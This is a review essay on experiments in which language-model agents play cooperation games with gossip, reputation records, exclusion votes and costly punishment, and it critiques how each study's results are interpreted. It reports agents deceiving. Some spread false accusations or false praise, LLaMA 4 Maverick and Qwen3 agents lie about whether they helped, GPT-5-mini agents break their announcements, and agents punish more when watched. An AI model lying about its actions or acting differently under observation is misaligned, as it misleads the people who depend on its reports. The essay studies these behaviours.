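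### Do reasoning models cooperate when it pays?

Zhu and colleagues conclude from these results that reasoning models cooperate when it is in their interest, while chat models often cooperate when it is not. They say this corrects Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who found reasoning models less cooperative. Zhu and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, o4-mini, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct as reasoning models, and the other four as chat models.

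Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct probably don't belong with the reasoning models. "Instruct" usually marks a version that answers directly, and Zhu and colleagues in their appendices describe both as weaker at reasoning. Moving them to the other group would make the reasoning models look more consistent, because Kimi-K2 gave in 52% of meetings at γ = 0.1, where giving loses money. But it would also leave only two reasoning models, a small basis for a general claim.

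DeepSeek-V3.1 provides the cleanest comparison because the same model was tested with its thinking mode on and off. With gossip and γ at 0.99, the two versions cooperated in 100% and 94% of meetings. Neither cooperated when the end of the game was known. At γ = 0.1, the version without thinking still gave in 27% of meetings, while the version with thinking never did. The model followed its incentives fairly well without thinking and more closely with it. Most of the evidence that chat models cooperate too much comes from GPT-4o Mini, and some comes from LLaMA 4 Maverick.

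Thinking made more difference in a second game, in which both partners decide at the same time whether to pay 1 unit to give the other 5. Each of five agents played the other four once. With gossip and no announced end, DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated in 100% of decisions with thinking and 68% without. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated in 23% and LLaMA 4 Maverick in 17%, far less than in the donation game. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 95%, but it also cooperated in 91% without gossip.

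### What agents wrote about refusals

Agents almost always praised donors who helped them. When donors refused, reasoning models criticized them in 74.5% of messages, while chat models used a neutral tone in 77.3%. Zhu and colleagues infer that reasoning models use gossip more actively to deter free riders.

The comparison is flawed because agents can criticise only refusals that happen. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner refused nobody in the main test, and o4-mini refused in only 2% of meetings. Nearly all the criticism therefore came from Kimi-K2 and Qwen3, the two models that probably aren't reasoning models. Among the chat models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made most of the refusals. The difference was much smaller in the game with simultaneous decisions, where reasoning models used a mocking, complaining or critical tone for 42.6% of defections and chat models for 38.2%.

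Harsh messages do not seem to be necessary for cooperation either. In the groups that cooperated best, almost all the messages were praise. The prospect of criticism may have kept these agents cooperating, as the reflections of o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner suggest. But in groups where agents criticised each other a great deal, gossip had, almost by definition, failed to prevent refusals.

Some messages were false. In one case a donor called Jack kept his unit, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent he had refused thanked him for cooperating. In another, a Qwen3 agent received help from Jack and then announced that he had defected. It advised the others not to help him and said that reliable feedback was essential. Neither agent had anything obvious to gain, so these may be misreadings of the prompt rather than attempts to deceive, though the false accusation would harm Jack equally in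 either case.

### Investments and product reviews

Zhu and colleagues also tried two settings closer to business. In the first, an investor sends some of its money to a partner, the program triples the amount, and the partner decides how much to return. Each then publishes a message about the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner invested nothing without gossip and 70% of its money with gossip. In the games with gossip, partners returned 47% of the tripled amount, or about 1.4 units for every unit invested, so both the investor and the partner gained.

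Other models gained less. With gossip, the share invested rose from nothing to 32% for o4-mini, from 20% to 42% for DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and from 39% to 47% for GPT-4o Mini. Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without gossip, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped making the tiny investments it had made without gossip. In this game an agent must choose an amount and trust a partner before seeing what the partner does, which apparently makes cooperation harder to start.

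The other setting was a market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller can make a good product at a cost of 1 or a poor one at no cost. A buyer can order a customised product for 3, order a standard one for 1, or buy nothing, and then reviews the seller in public. A customised product is worth 6 to the buyer if it is good and 3 if it is poor. The seller earns 2 from a good one and 3 from a poor one, while the buyer gains 3 from a good one and nothing from a poor one. A buyer who expects poor quality should therefore order the standard product, from which both sides gain only 1.

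With reviews, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's sellers raised the share of good products from 11% to 99%, and its buyers raised the share of customised orders from 8% to 95%. Average earnings per transaction nearly doubled for sellers and nearly tripled for buyers. Kimi-K2's sellers also raised their share of good products, from 26% to 99%, but its buyers did not trust them enough to customise more than 38% of purchases, and the sellers earned less than they had without reviews.

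Two results here fit badly with the pattern in the donation game. Even without reviews, 82% of o4-mini's products were good, although a self-interested seller who will never meet the buyer again should make poor ones. GPT-4o Mini, the most generous model in the donation game, made good products in only 13% of cases with reviews, sold no customised ones and earned no more than it did without reviews. This is possibly because the donation game calls the donor's options "cooperate" and "defect", which may have made GPT-4o Mini more likely to choose the nicer word, whereas a seller chooses between "H" and "L".

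### Silent and dishonest agents

To see how a group deals with an outsider, Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent that never gives or publishes a message. The other agents gave it less and less as it met more of them and bad reports accumulated in the log. One agent, using DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, criticised the greedy agent's repeated defection when they met and wrote in its reflection that criticism would deter such behaviour in future.

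The greedy agent's silence makes this an easier test than it appears. If Anna refuses to help the greedy agent, it is the only witness and reports nothing, so she can punish it without risking her reputation. A free rider that complained about every refusal would make the test harder, because other agents would have to decide whether Anna's refusal was justified.

A pair of dishonest agents came closer to this. They never gave, falsely praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents earned more on average than the liars. Zhu and colleagues explain that capable agents compared several witnesses' reports, checked them against their own experience and discounted the false ones. In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues describe the result without mentioning that some models failed.

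A conspiracy of two liars is the easiest to detect, because honest witnesses will usually outnumber them. Comparing the earnings of honest agents and liars is also a limited measure, since it shows whether lying was profitable but not whether some honest agents lost help because of false reports. The public summary of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* calls for safeguards against both false gossip and unfair exclusion.

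More models failed when donors could also publish reports about themselves. The recipient still wrote its message, so a donor who lied could expect the recipient to contradict the lie. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner cooperated in every meeting and always told the truth. o4-mini cooperated 94% of the time and was honest 97% of the time, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated 92% of the time and was honest 91% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated in 73% and 71% of meetings, and about nine in ten of their reports were true.

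The other three models did far worse. Compared with when only recipients could report, cooperation fell from 94% to 15% for LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% for Kimi-K2 and from 69% to zero for Qwen3. LLaMA 4 Maverick was honest in 15% of meetings, the same share in which it cooperated, which suggests that it claimed to have helped nearly every time it had not. In one reflection, a Qwen3 agent expected the recipient to expose its lie. It lied anyway because it thought later readers might not know whom to believe in the first round, and because the saving of 1 unit was certain. Since every agent in the group used the same model, this reasoning led them all to refuse, and none earned anything.

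Zhu and colleagues say that their system still promotes cooperation across most models in this test, and five of the eight did cooperate in at least 70% of meetings. But for three models, letting donors dispute the recipients' reports eliminated most or all of the cooperation that gossip had achieved, even though the reports were as available as before and donors had gained nothing else.

### Words or a single digit

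Finally, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a signal of 0 or 1. In one version, the instructions explained that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a warning. In the other, the agents had to work out the meaning. The table again shows the percentage of meetings in which the donor gave, with γ at 0.99 and no announced end.

| Model | Messages | Digit, meaning explained | Digit, meaning unexplained |
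|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 100 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 47 | 26 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94 | 81 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 99 | 20 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 56 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 36 | 19 |

When the signals had no agreed meaning, cooperation collapsed in five models, including o4-mini. One o4-mini donor refused to give, reasoning that nobody could enforce anything with such signals. The recipient then sent a 0, just as it would have if the instructions had explained the code. The agents could have followed the obvious convention, but the donor did not expect the others to do so.

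Zhu and colleagues argue that a digit is no substitute for messages even when its meaning is explained, because four models cooperated less with it. This is weak evidence, since there were only five runs, none of the differences is much larger than its standard error, and the other four models did at least as well with the digit as with messages. The tests show much more clearly that agents need to know in advance how others will read a signal. Messages in ordinary language need no extra instructions, because every model has learned from human text that a warning about someone is a reason not to help them.

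## Private gossip and the choice of partners

In the system that Zhu and colleagues tested, every message went to the whole group, and agents had to play whomever they met. People usually gossip more selectively, telling one friend what a third person did, and they can stop dealing with someone they no longer trust. Agents can do both in RepuNet, which Ren, Fu and colleagues tested on groups of 20 in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025; "MASs" are multi-agent systems).

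### From an encounter to a broken tie

Suppose Anna and Carl have just played a round. The program then calls Anna's language model several times, with a different task each time.

1. Anna writes down Carl's reputation as a short description and a score from −1 to 1. Her instructions are to consider how trustworthy he is, how willing to help and cooperate, and how competent. She also updates her own reputation, meaning how she thinks others see her.
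2. She decides whether to keep Carl as a possible partner. Ties run in one direction, so she can drop him without his agreement.
3. She considers how satisfied she is with Carl's behaviour, given her own values, and decides whether to tell anyone. If she does, she picks one listener from her network.
4. The listener, Ben, summarises her report and rates its credibility on a five-point scale. His instructions are to consider Anna's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip he has found unbelievable.
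5. Ben updates his own record of Carl's reputation. If he already has a tie to Carl, he decides whether to keep it.

In RepuNet, an agent cannot form a tie to another agent it has never met, however good the gossip it hears about that agent. Gossip can therefore lead to an agent losing partners, but it cannot directly bring the agent new ones.

Each report reaches only one listener, so agents may hold different opinions of Carl. In Pires and colleagues' population model, such disagreements destroyed cooperation under the stricter assessment rules. RepuNet has no fixed assessment rule, and each agent forms its own judgment of Carl from his behaviour.

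### Three scenarios with and without RepuNet

Ren and colleagues tried the system in three scenarios. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 5.

In the second scenario, residents of a community decide whether to join a programme to reduce energy use. Joining is inconvenient, but it lowers the demand for electricity, which benefits everyone. The residents talk in pairs and can change their decision every five rounds.

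In the third scenario, a trustee proposes to an investor how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, the money doubles, and the trustee then either divides it as agreed or breaks the agreement.

The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small chat model from 2024. Ren and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked gossip, reputations or both, and ran each version five times. The table shows the average percentage of cooperation over the last five rounds.

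| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Reputations, no gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip, no reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Reputations matter far more than gossip. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as the margins of error. Removing reputations lowered it by 47 points or more. Cooperation fell below 20% only in the groups that had neither reputations nor gossip, although Ren and colleagues write that it fell that low when reputations were removed. Gossip without reputations may have helped somewhat in the prisoner's dilemma, although the margin of error there was 21 points.

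Gossip probably added so little because these agents could meet the same partner again and judge from experience, whereas the donors that Zhu and colleagues studied had to rely on messages alone. The gossip in RepuNet was also mostly praise, which can at most preserve a tie. In the energy scenario, an automatic classifier rated about 90% of it as positive. Ren and colleagues think people gossip more negatively than this. But most residents had joined the programme, so there wasn't much to complain about.

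The result holds for more than one model. In the prisoner's dilemma, RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025.

In snapshots from one run of each scenario, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters, and those with bad reputations ended up isolated. Ren and colleagues argue that this prevents exploitation and stabilises cooperation. But none of their four versions kept the reputations while removing the choice of partners, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of cutting ties from the effect of reputations.

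The energy scenario suggests that reputation can encourage cooperation even when isolated agents lose nothing material. A resident whom nobody talks to still benefits when the others use less electricity, yet participation reached 85%. This may be because RepuNet has agents describe their own reputation after every encounter, with willingness to help and cooperate as one of the criteria. Doing so may remind them to cooperate, however they expect others to respond. The criterion also makes the strong correlation between reputation and cooperation in all three scenarios less surprising, since the agents had instructions to count cooperation towards a good reputation.

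### Half the agents were altruists

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on altruistic agents added by the experimenters, and so does not show how purely self-interested agents could cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the experimenters did describe ten of the 20 agents as "altruistic and cooperative". The other ten are "rational and self-interested" and often seek personal gain "even at the expense of others". The remaining two scenarios have the same split. In the energy scenario, the descriptions almost instruct some of the altruists to join. One, for example, is "eager to explore the possibility of enrolling".

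If the groups without RepuNet had the same mix, however, the altruists alone cannot explain the results, because the system changed the behaviour of both types. In those groups only 19% of residents, or about four out of 20, joined the energy programme, so at least six of the ten altruists stayed out. With RepuNet about 17 residents joined, at least seven of whom must have been self-interested.

Still, the altruists may have been necessary. If some agents cooperate from the start, a selfish agent has partners worth keeping and a reason to treat them well. If everyone defects, an agent loses nothing when a partner leaves. Ren and colleagues show that reputations can spread and maintain cooperation, but they report no runs without altruists, so their experiment doesn't show whether reputations can also start it.

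The self-interested agents also had more freedom than Zhu and colleagues' agents, whose sole goal was to maximise their own payoff. An agent that only "tends to prioritize" its own benefits can cooperate quite often and still fit that description.

### Gossip and a vote to exclude

A group can also shut out a free rider, leaving the free rider with no partners. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, tested how agents respond to this threat by rerunning a human experiment that Feinberg, Willer and Schultz published in 2014. The agents used GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024.

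The public goods game is the same as in Wu, Balliet and Van Lange's experiment, with groups of four, new partners every round and 10 points each. Everyone plays six rounds under each of three sets of rules:

- In the basic game, players only contribute.
- In the gossip game, each player can also send an anonymous note about one group member to that member's next partners.
- In the exclusion game, players can read the notes and then vote anonymously to exclude someone. Two votes keep a player out for one round, in which that player earns nothing.

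When three players remain, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.5, so each point in the pool still returns half a point to every player. The others therefore lose nothing by excluding a complete free rider. Suppose Carl gives nothing and the other three give 10 each. With Carl in the group, each of them receives 30 × 2 / 4 = 15 points from the pool. Without him, each receives 30 × 1.5 / 3 = 15. Carl, who would have earned 25, gets nothing. But if the notes were wrong and Carl would have given 10, the others would have received 20 each, so they each lose 5 points by excluding him. This gives the voters a reason to care whether the gossip is true.

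Cross and colleagues started with the agent design from their first study, on third-party punishment. Each agent has a persona, such as a charity director who believes in karma or a ruthless executive. Before deciding, it reflects on what the other players are like and how they might react. They then added other kinds of reflection to see which design behaved most like people, and ran each design in five sessions of 24 agents. The table shows the average total contribution over six rounds, out of a possible 60 points.

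| Players | Basic game | Gossip | Gossip and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2014 | 17.5 | 29.8 | 42.9 |
| Agents, starting design | 27.4 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| Agents, with strategic reflection | 12.5 | 30.4 | 35.8 |
| Agents, with emotional reflection | 29.1 | 36.8 | 34.6 |

Gossip alone raised contributions in all these designs and in two simpler ones without reflection on other players. It added 8 points with the starting design, compared with 12 among people. Exclusion added another 13 points among people but only about 1 among these agents, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

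Exclusion made a clear difference only when the agents were given strategic reflection, an extra prompt to work out how to maximise their own long-term earnings "selfishly". Exclusion then added 5 points. These agents' contributions also fell from round to round in the basic game and rose in the exclusion game, as people's had. In the gossip game they stayed flat, while people's had declined. Agents prompted to reflect on emotions gave slightly less with exclusion than with gossip alone.

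Cross and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning is the critical component, but the table allows a more specific reading. Strategic reflection made agents give much less in the basic game and somewhat less in the gossip game. When they faced exclusion, they gave about the same amount with reflection (35.8 points) as without it (36.7 points). So the threat of exclusion kept selfish agents contributing about as much as the less selfish ones did anyway, and it has little effect on agents that already contribute for other reasons.

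The match is weaker evidence about people than it seems, because the researchers knew the human results and kept adding components until the agents reproduced most of them. The strategic prompt also asked agents whether they should become more or less cooperative "given the condition you are in", which encourages them to treat the three games differently. GPT-4o may also have learned about the 2014 experiment from its training data. The agents varied much less than the people did. In the exclusion game, the standard deviation of contributions was 6.6 points for agents with strategic reflection and 14.8 for people.

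Cross and colleagues also let these agents talk openly before each round of the exclusion game. Average contributions rose from 35.8 to 38.2 points, and the gain was particularly clear in the first round, when the agents had no gossip to rely on. The researchers predict the same effect in people but have not yet tested it.

### A record of who told the truth

To choose partners well, agents have to know whose word they can trust. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 agents using GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, in a network where each had about five neighbours. Agents had a record of their neighbours' truthfulness but could not change neighbours.

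In the game, agents build clean industry, polluting industry and military force, and can attack a neighbour to take its industry. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, as does any military force that clean industry does not offset. If the biosphere runs out within the game's 40 turns, everyone loses. The agents also falsely believe that they can restore it.

Each turn, agents tell their neighbours whether they will attack next turn and, if so, whom. Bhandary and colleagues count an announcement as a lie if the agent then does something else. In the reputation-memory condition, every agent also sees a summary of how well each neighbour's past announcements matched its actions. The researchers tested this both with and without telling agents in the prompt that lying was allowed.

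Memory left the overall rate of lying largely unchanged. Agents lied in 44% of announcements without explicit permission to lie and in 65% with it. In most of these lies, agents either did not carry out a threat or attacked a different neighbour from the one they had named. Memory did reduce backstabbing, in which an agent promises peace and then attacks, but this made up at most about 2% of announcements in any condition.

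Outcomes nevertheless improved, as the table shows.

| | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Biosphere left, lying not mentioned | 40% | 54% |
| Biosphere left, lying allowed | 46% | 61% |
| Agents surviving, lying not mentioned | 26% | 32% |
| Agents surviving, lying allowed | 40% | 47% |

Across both versions, the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13% to zero. Judging from the percentages, there were about 30 runs on each side, so this was probably a drop from four collapses to none, which could be chance. The gain in the biosphere is more convincing because it was about the same size whether or not agents were allowed to lie. The number of attacks hardly changed, and even in the best condition more than half the agents did not survive.

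It is unclear why the record helped. It may have shown agents which threats to take seriously, so that they wasted less on defence, but Bhandary and colleagues did not test this. The record also differs from a reputation for cooperating. An agent can keep a perfect record by carrying out every attack it announces, and it counts as dishonest if it threatens a neighbour and then decides not to attack.

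### Leaving instead of retaliating

Partner choice lets agents act on gossip without appearing to defect or harming bystanders. In the donation game, Anna can act on a bad report about Carl only by refusing to help him, and others may mistake her refusal for free riding. In RepuNet, she can drop him as a partner and keep cooperating with everyone else. In the exclusion game, withholding her contribution would hurt the other players too, but she can vote to exclude him instead.

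The rerun by Cross and colleagues is the best evidence of how much exclusion adds to gossip, since the gossip and exclusion games differ mainly in the vote. Exclusion added 5 points out of 60 for agents that were thinking about their own earnings, on top of the 18 from gossip. It produced no reliable gain for the other agents. RepuNet produced much larger effects, but these may come more from agents judging each other and themselves than from cutting ties.

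Cutting ties also makes mistakes harder to correct. If Ben drops Carl because of a false report, he may never see Carl cooperate again. A later favourable report would not restore the tie, because gossip in RepuNet only prompts a listener to decide whether to keep an existing tie. Carl would have to meet Ben again by chance. In the exclusion game, Carl would be back after one round and could show that the others were wrong about him. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Cross and colleagues report how often agents shut out someone who had been cooperating.

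## Observers who pay to punish

Third-party punishment tests whether an agent will give up something of its own to enforce a standard, because the observer pays to reduce the earnings of someone who has not harmed it. Refusing to help a free rider saves the agent money, and voting to exclude one usually costs nothing, so neither shows that willingness.

Fehr and Fischbacher introduced the standard version of this experiment for human subjects in the early 2000s. One player divided money with another, who could do nothing about the split. As *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment* describes the game, an observer had 50 units and could spend them to punish the player who had divided the money, who lost 3 units for each unit spent. A self-interested observer would spend nothing, but people did pay to punish.

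Several experiments with language models use a simpler version, in which the observer only chooses whether to punish. Suppose Carl and Ben earn 30 points together, and Carl keeps 18 and gives Ben 12. Anna watches and has 10 points of her own. She can accept the split or pay 4 points to take away everything Carl earned.

| Anna's choice | Anna | Carl | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 18 | 12 |
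| Punish | 6 | 0 | 12 |

Ben gets 12 points either way, so Anna cannot be punishing to compensate him. She never meets Carl again, so she gains nothing if he behaves better afterwards. The game measures willingness to punish fairly directly. It can't test whether punishment makes anyone cooperate, because the experimenters fix Carl's split in advance.

### How agents respond to unfairness and cost

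In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave this game to four models and 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults. Each participant made 60 decisions, one for every combination of six splits, from 15:15 to 20:10, and ten costs, from 0 to 9 points. The chat models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning models were o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran the models in June and July 2025. They created 1,017 agents from each model and gave every agent the age, gender and psychological test scores of one human participant.

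People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as punishment became more expensive. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, an extra 1.7 points for the recipient cut the odds of punishment by 63%, and an extra 2.9 points of cost cut them by 55%. People weighed the cost even though a point was worth 0.01 yuan and the most expensive punishment cost them about one US cent.

The agents behaved more as if they were applying a rule. They rarely punished an equal split, but their punishment rate jumped at 16:14 and hardly rose further as the split became more unequal. Cost affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment was more expensive. At average levels of unfairness and cost, the odds of punishing were 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues'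 printed odds ratio for DeepSeek-V3 does not match their own estimate.

Punishing a 16:14 split is excessive by most standards. An observer that gives up 9 points to do so destroys 25 of the 40 points in the game because Carl kept 1 point more than his half. This is partly a result of the design, which has no smaller penalty. But people given the same two options were much more willing to leave a small inequality unpunished.

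The instructions may also encourage a rigid rule. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier run a similar 60-trial task with five models and 54 people, in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*. Two of Liu's co-authors also worked on this earlier study. Its instructions said that giving exactly half might indicate a fair split, and that other allocations were "not absolutely fair". An agent that takes this literally has a reason to treat a 16:14 split like a 20:10 split.

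Even with these instructions, the models differed widely. DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly every unequal split whatever it cost, while Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished at all. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were the most similar to people, responding to both unfairness and cost. This is hard to reconcile with the later study, where GPT-3.5 was by far the least human-like of the four models. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are developing much as people do, from rigid rules towards a balance of fairness and cost. The evidence is thin because it comes from four models, and the oldest of them behaved quite differently in two versions of nearly the same task.

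### Does reported emotion drive the punishment?

Liu and colleagues also asked people and agents to rate how pleasant or unpleasant their emotion was, and how intense, on scales from −100 to 100, both after seeing the split and after deciding. Agents reported stronger reactions to unfair splits than people did. Like people, all the models except GPT-3.5 reported more positive emotions after punishing than after accepting.

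Liu and colleagues conclude that the models prioritize emotion over cost. They trained a program to predict each group's decisions from unfairness, cost and the two emotion ratings given before the decision, and calculated how much each factor contributed to the predictions. For people, unfairness contributed 34%, cost 31%, and the pleasantness rating 21%. The pleasantness rating contributed most for the reasoning models, at 43% for o3-mini and 41% for DeepSeek-R1, while unfairness contributed most for the two chat models. Cost contributed 11% to 28% across the four models, less than for people.

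These figures show that the ratings predict the decision well, but not that emotion drives it. An agent that has classified a split as unfair can report an unpleasant emotion and then punish, without the emotion influencing the choice. The decision may even come before the rating. In Zhou and colleagues' task, an agent gave its first emotion rating, its choice and its second rating in a single reply. A reasoning model reasons before it replies, so it could decide to punish and then give a matching rating. If Liu and colleagues collected the answers in a similar way, this would help explain why ratings and choices matched most closely in the reasoning models.

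It might also explain another of their findings. As punishment became more expensive, emotion accounted for less of the effect of unfairness on people's decisions, but more of its effect on the reasoning models' decisions. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that simulated emotion settles difficult decisions. But a model that has decided to pay a high price may report a stronger emotion to justify it.

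Liu and colleagues tested whether emotion has a causal effect by running the task again without asking the agents about their emotions. They also had 76 people make decisions before, during and after a stage in which they reported their emotions. Asking about emotion increased punishment in people and in all four models. The last column of the table, calculated from the researchers' estimates, shows how many times higher the odds of punishment were when they asked. The middle column shows the correlation between unpleasant emotion and punishment in the main study, after accounting for cost.

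| Group | Correlation of unpleasant emotion with punishment | Odds of punishment when asked about emotion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 2 times |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | about 170 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | 11 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 5 times |
| o3-mini | 0.73 | 2 times |

The experiment shows that asking agents about their feelings changes what they do, but it is much less clear that emotion causes the change. The question had the largest effect in the model whose reported emotions were least related to punishment, and the smallest in the model where they were most closely related. GPT-3.5 reported unpleasant emotions even after equal splits, so its ratings can hardly have guided its choices. A simpler explanation is that the question suggests to the model that something upsetting has happened and that it should react.

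Liu and colleagues used a control task to separate the effect of emotion from that of answering an extra question. In it, 66 people solved simple sums and gave the answers on the same grid that others used for emotions. The sums made no difference to how often people punished, so the content of the question does seem to matter for people. The agents did not do this task, so the two effects were not separated for them. A more direct test would be to replace an agent's emotion rating with a neutral one and see whether it still punished.

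Asking the agents to rate their feelings before each decision also made them harsher towards slightly unfair splits and less sensitive to cost. The rigid behaviour in the main study is therefore partly a result of how the researchers measured emotion. Agents working in a market or an office would not normally have to rate their feelings first, and might punish less.

### Punishing as a victim and as an observer

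In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared chat and reasoning models from four companies in several short games. They ran 100 trials of each game with each model and did not ask about emotion. In two of the games, the model could punish an offender by paying 6 points to take away 30.

In the second-party game, the model is the victim. It and its partner each start with 100 points, and either can give the other 50, which the program doubles. The model is told that it gave 50 and its partner gave nothing, which leaves the model with 50 points and the partner with 200.

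In the third-party game, the model observes two other players. All three start with 100 points. One player takes points from the other, gaining 30 while the victim loses 50. The model can then remove the 30 points the offender gained. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model punished.

| Model | Type | As victim | As observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat | 13 | 98 |
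| o1 | Reasoning | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Chat | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 79 | 100 |

Li and Shirado conclude in their summary that reasoning models enforce norms less. This holds for victims in all four model families, but for observers in only two. As observers, DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet punished more with extended thinking on than off. The Claude comparison is the most informative because it uses a single model, while the models in the other pairs also differ in ways unrelated to reasoning.

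"Calculated greed" describes the reasoning models' contributions better than their punishment. DeepSeek-R1 contributed nothing in any of 100 one-round public goods games, but it paid 6 points to punish a thief in every trial, which a selfish player would not do. So an agent may enforce a standard that it doesn't follow itself. GPT-4o, by contrast, contributed in 96 of 100 public goods games but seldom punished a partner who had given it nothing. How cooperative a model is, therefore, is a poor predictor of whether it will punish, or in which role.

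GPT-4o punished nearly every time on behalf of others but rarely for itself. This could reflect unusual selflessness, but the two games differ in more than who the victim is. In the second-party game the partner only fails to give, while in the third-party game the offender takes points and destroys some of them. Removing 30 points also returns the offender to exactly 100, whereas in the second-party game it leaves the partner far ahead. GPT-4o may treat theft as worse than stinginess, or prefer a penalty proportionate to the offence.

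Punishing also cost an observer only 6% of its starting points, compared with an average of 45% in Liu and colleagues' game. Li and Shirado did not vary the price, so their results cannot show how much more the models would have paid.

### Does punishing make an agent more trusted?

An observer who pays to punish may recover the cost later if others trust people who punish. Jordan and colleagues reported in 2016 that people trust punishers more and that punishers are more trustworthy. Cross and colleagues tested both findings with GPT-4o agents before studying gossip and exclusion.

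In the first stage, a player with $10 shares none of it. An observer can pay $2 to reduce that player's money by $6. In the second stage, a new player, the chooser, learns what the observer did and then sends the observer money in a trust game, where the experimenters triple the amount sent.

The simplest agents punished every time, so the researchers had no non-punishers to compare them with. To vary the agents' behavior, they gave them personas, including 40 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for Cross and colleagues. About two-thirds of the agents then punished, but choosers sent more to punishers than to non-punishers only after the researchers added the prompt to reflect on the other player. The table compares these agents with the people in the 2016 study.

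| Average share of available money | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 62% | 50% |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45% | 41% |
| Returned by punishers | 45% | 55% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 37% | 45% |

Both human findings reappear, although the difference in trust is smaller. The difference in trustworthiness is less impressive than it seems, because an agent's persona influences both whether it punishes and whether it returns money. Before each decision, the agent also describes its approach to fairness and to maximising its own payoff. An agent playing a fair-minded character will tend to punish selfishness and return money, while one playing a ruthless executive will do neither, so the experiment shows that GPT-4o plays its characters consistently.

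Without personas, every agent punished, so punishment would be useless as a signal in this group. The same problem could arise wherever many copies of a model deal with each other under similar instructions. A chooser can use punishment to judge trustworthiness only if trustworthy agents are more likely to punish than others.

The extra trust probably didn't cover the cost of punishing either. Suppose the chooser also has $10. It sends a punisher about 90 cents more than a non-punisher, which becomes $2.70. An observer must keep about three-quarters of that extra money to recover the $2 it spent on punishing. The punishers in the experiment kept 45% of what they received, so on average they lost money by punishing.

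Concern for reputation still seems to have affected the observers. When the researchers told them that choosers would learn of their decision, 64.8% punished, compared with 48.9% when the researchers promised to keep it private. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to reputation and the remaining punishment to an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness.

The 16-point difference is good evidence that these agents respond to being watched, because the personas were of the same kind in both conditions. The 48.9% figure is much harder to interpret because it depends on how many fair-minded characters Claude wrote, and it would presumably fall if more of the characters were ruthless. As estimates of why people punish, both numbers are predictions that Cross and colleagues have not yet tested on human participants.

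### Are the models repeating published experiments?

All these games come from well-known human experiments, and reports of them are probably in the models' training data. An agent that punishes an unfair split may therefore be reproducing what it has learned about the experiment rather than weighing the situation. Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection in 2025 against a study of how agents agree on names for things, arguing that nobody could distinguish its results from repetition of a memorised experiment.

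The objection is most damaging to research that uses agents as substitutes for people, as Cross and colleagues do. If GPT-4o has learned that people trust punishers, its agents add no new evidence that people do. The objection matters less for predicting how agents will treat each other, because a habit copied from human experiments still affects their behavior. But the habit might appear only in situations that resemble those experiments.

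If the simplest form of the objection were right, the agents would match the human data, and they do not. Liu and colleagues' agents punished much more than people did and were less sensitive to cost. Cross and colleagues' choosers varied far less than human choosers in how much they sent, and ignored punishment until prompted to think about their partner. A model could still have learned the conclusion of the human studies, that people punish unfairness and trust those who punish it, without learning the numbers. One would expect such a model to follow something like a rigid rule against all unequal splits.

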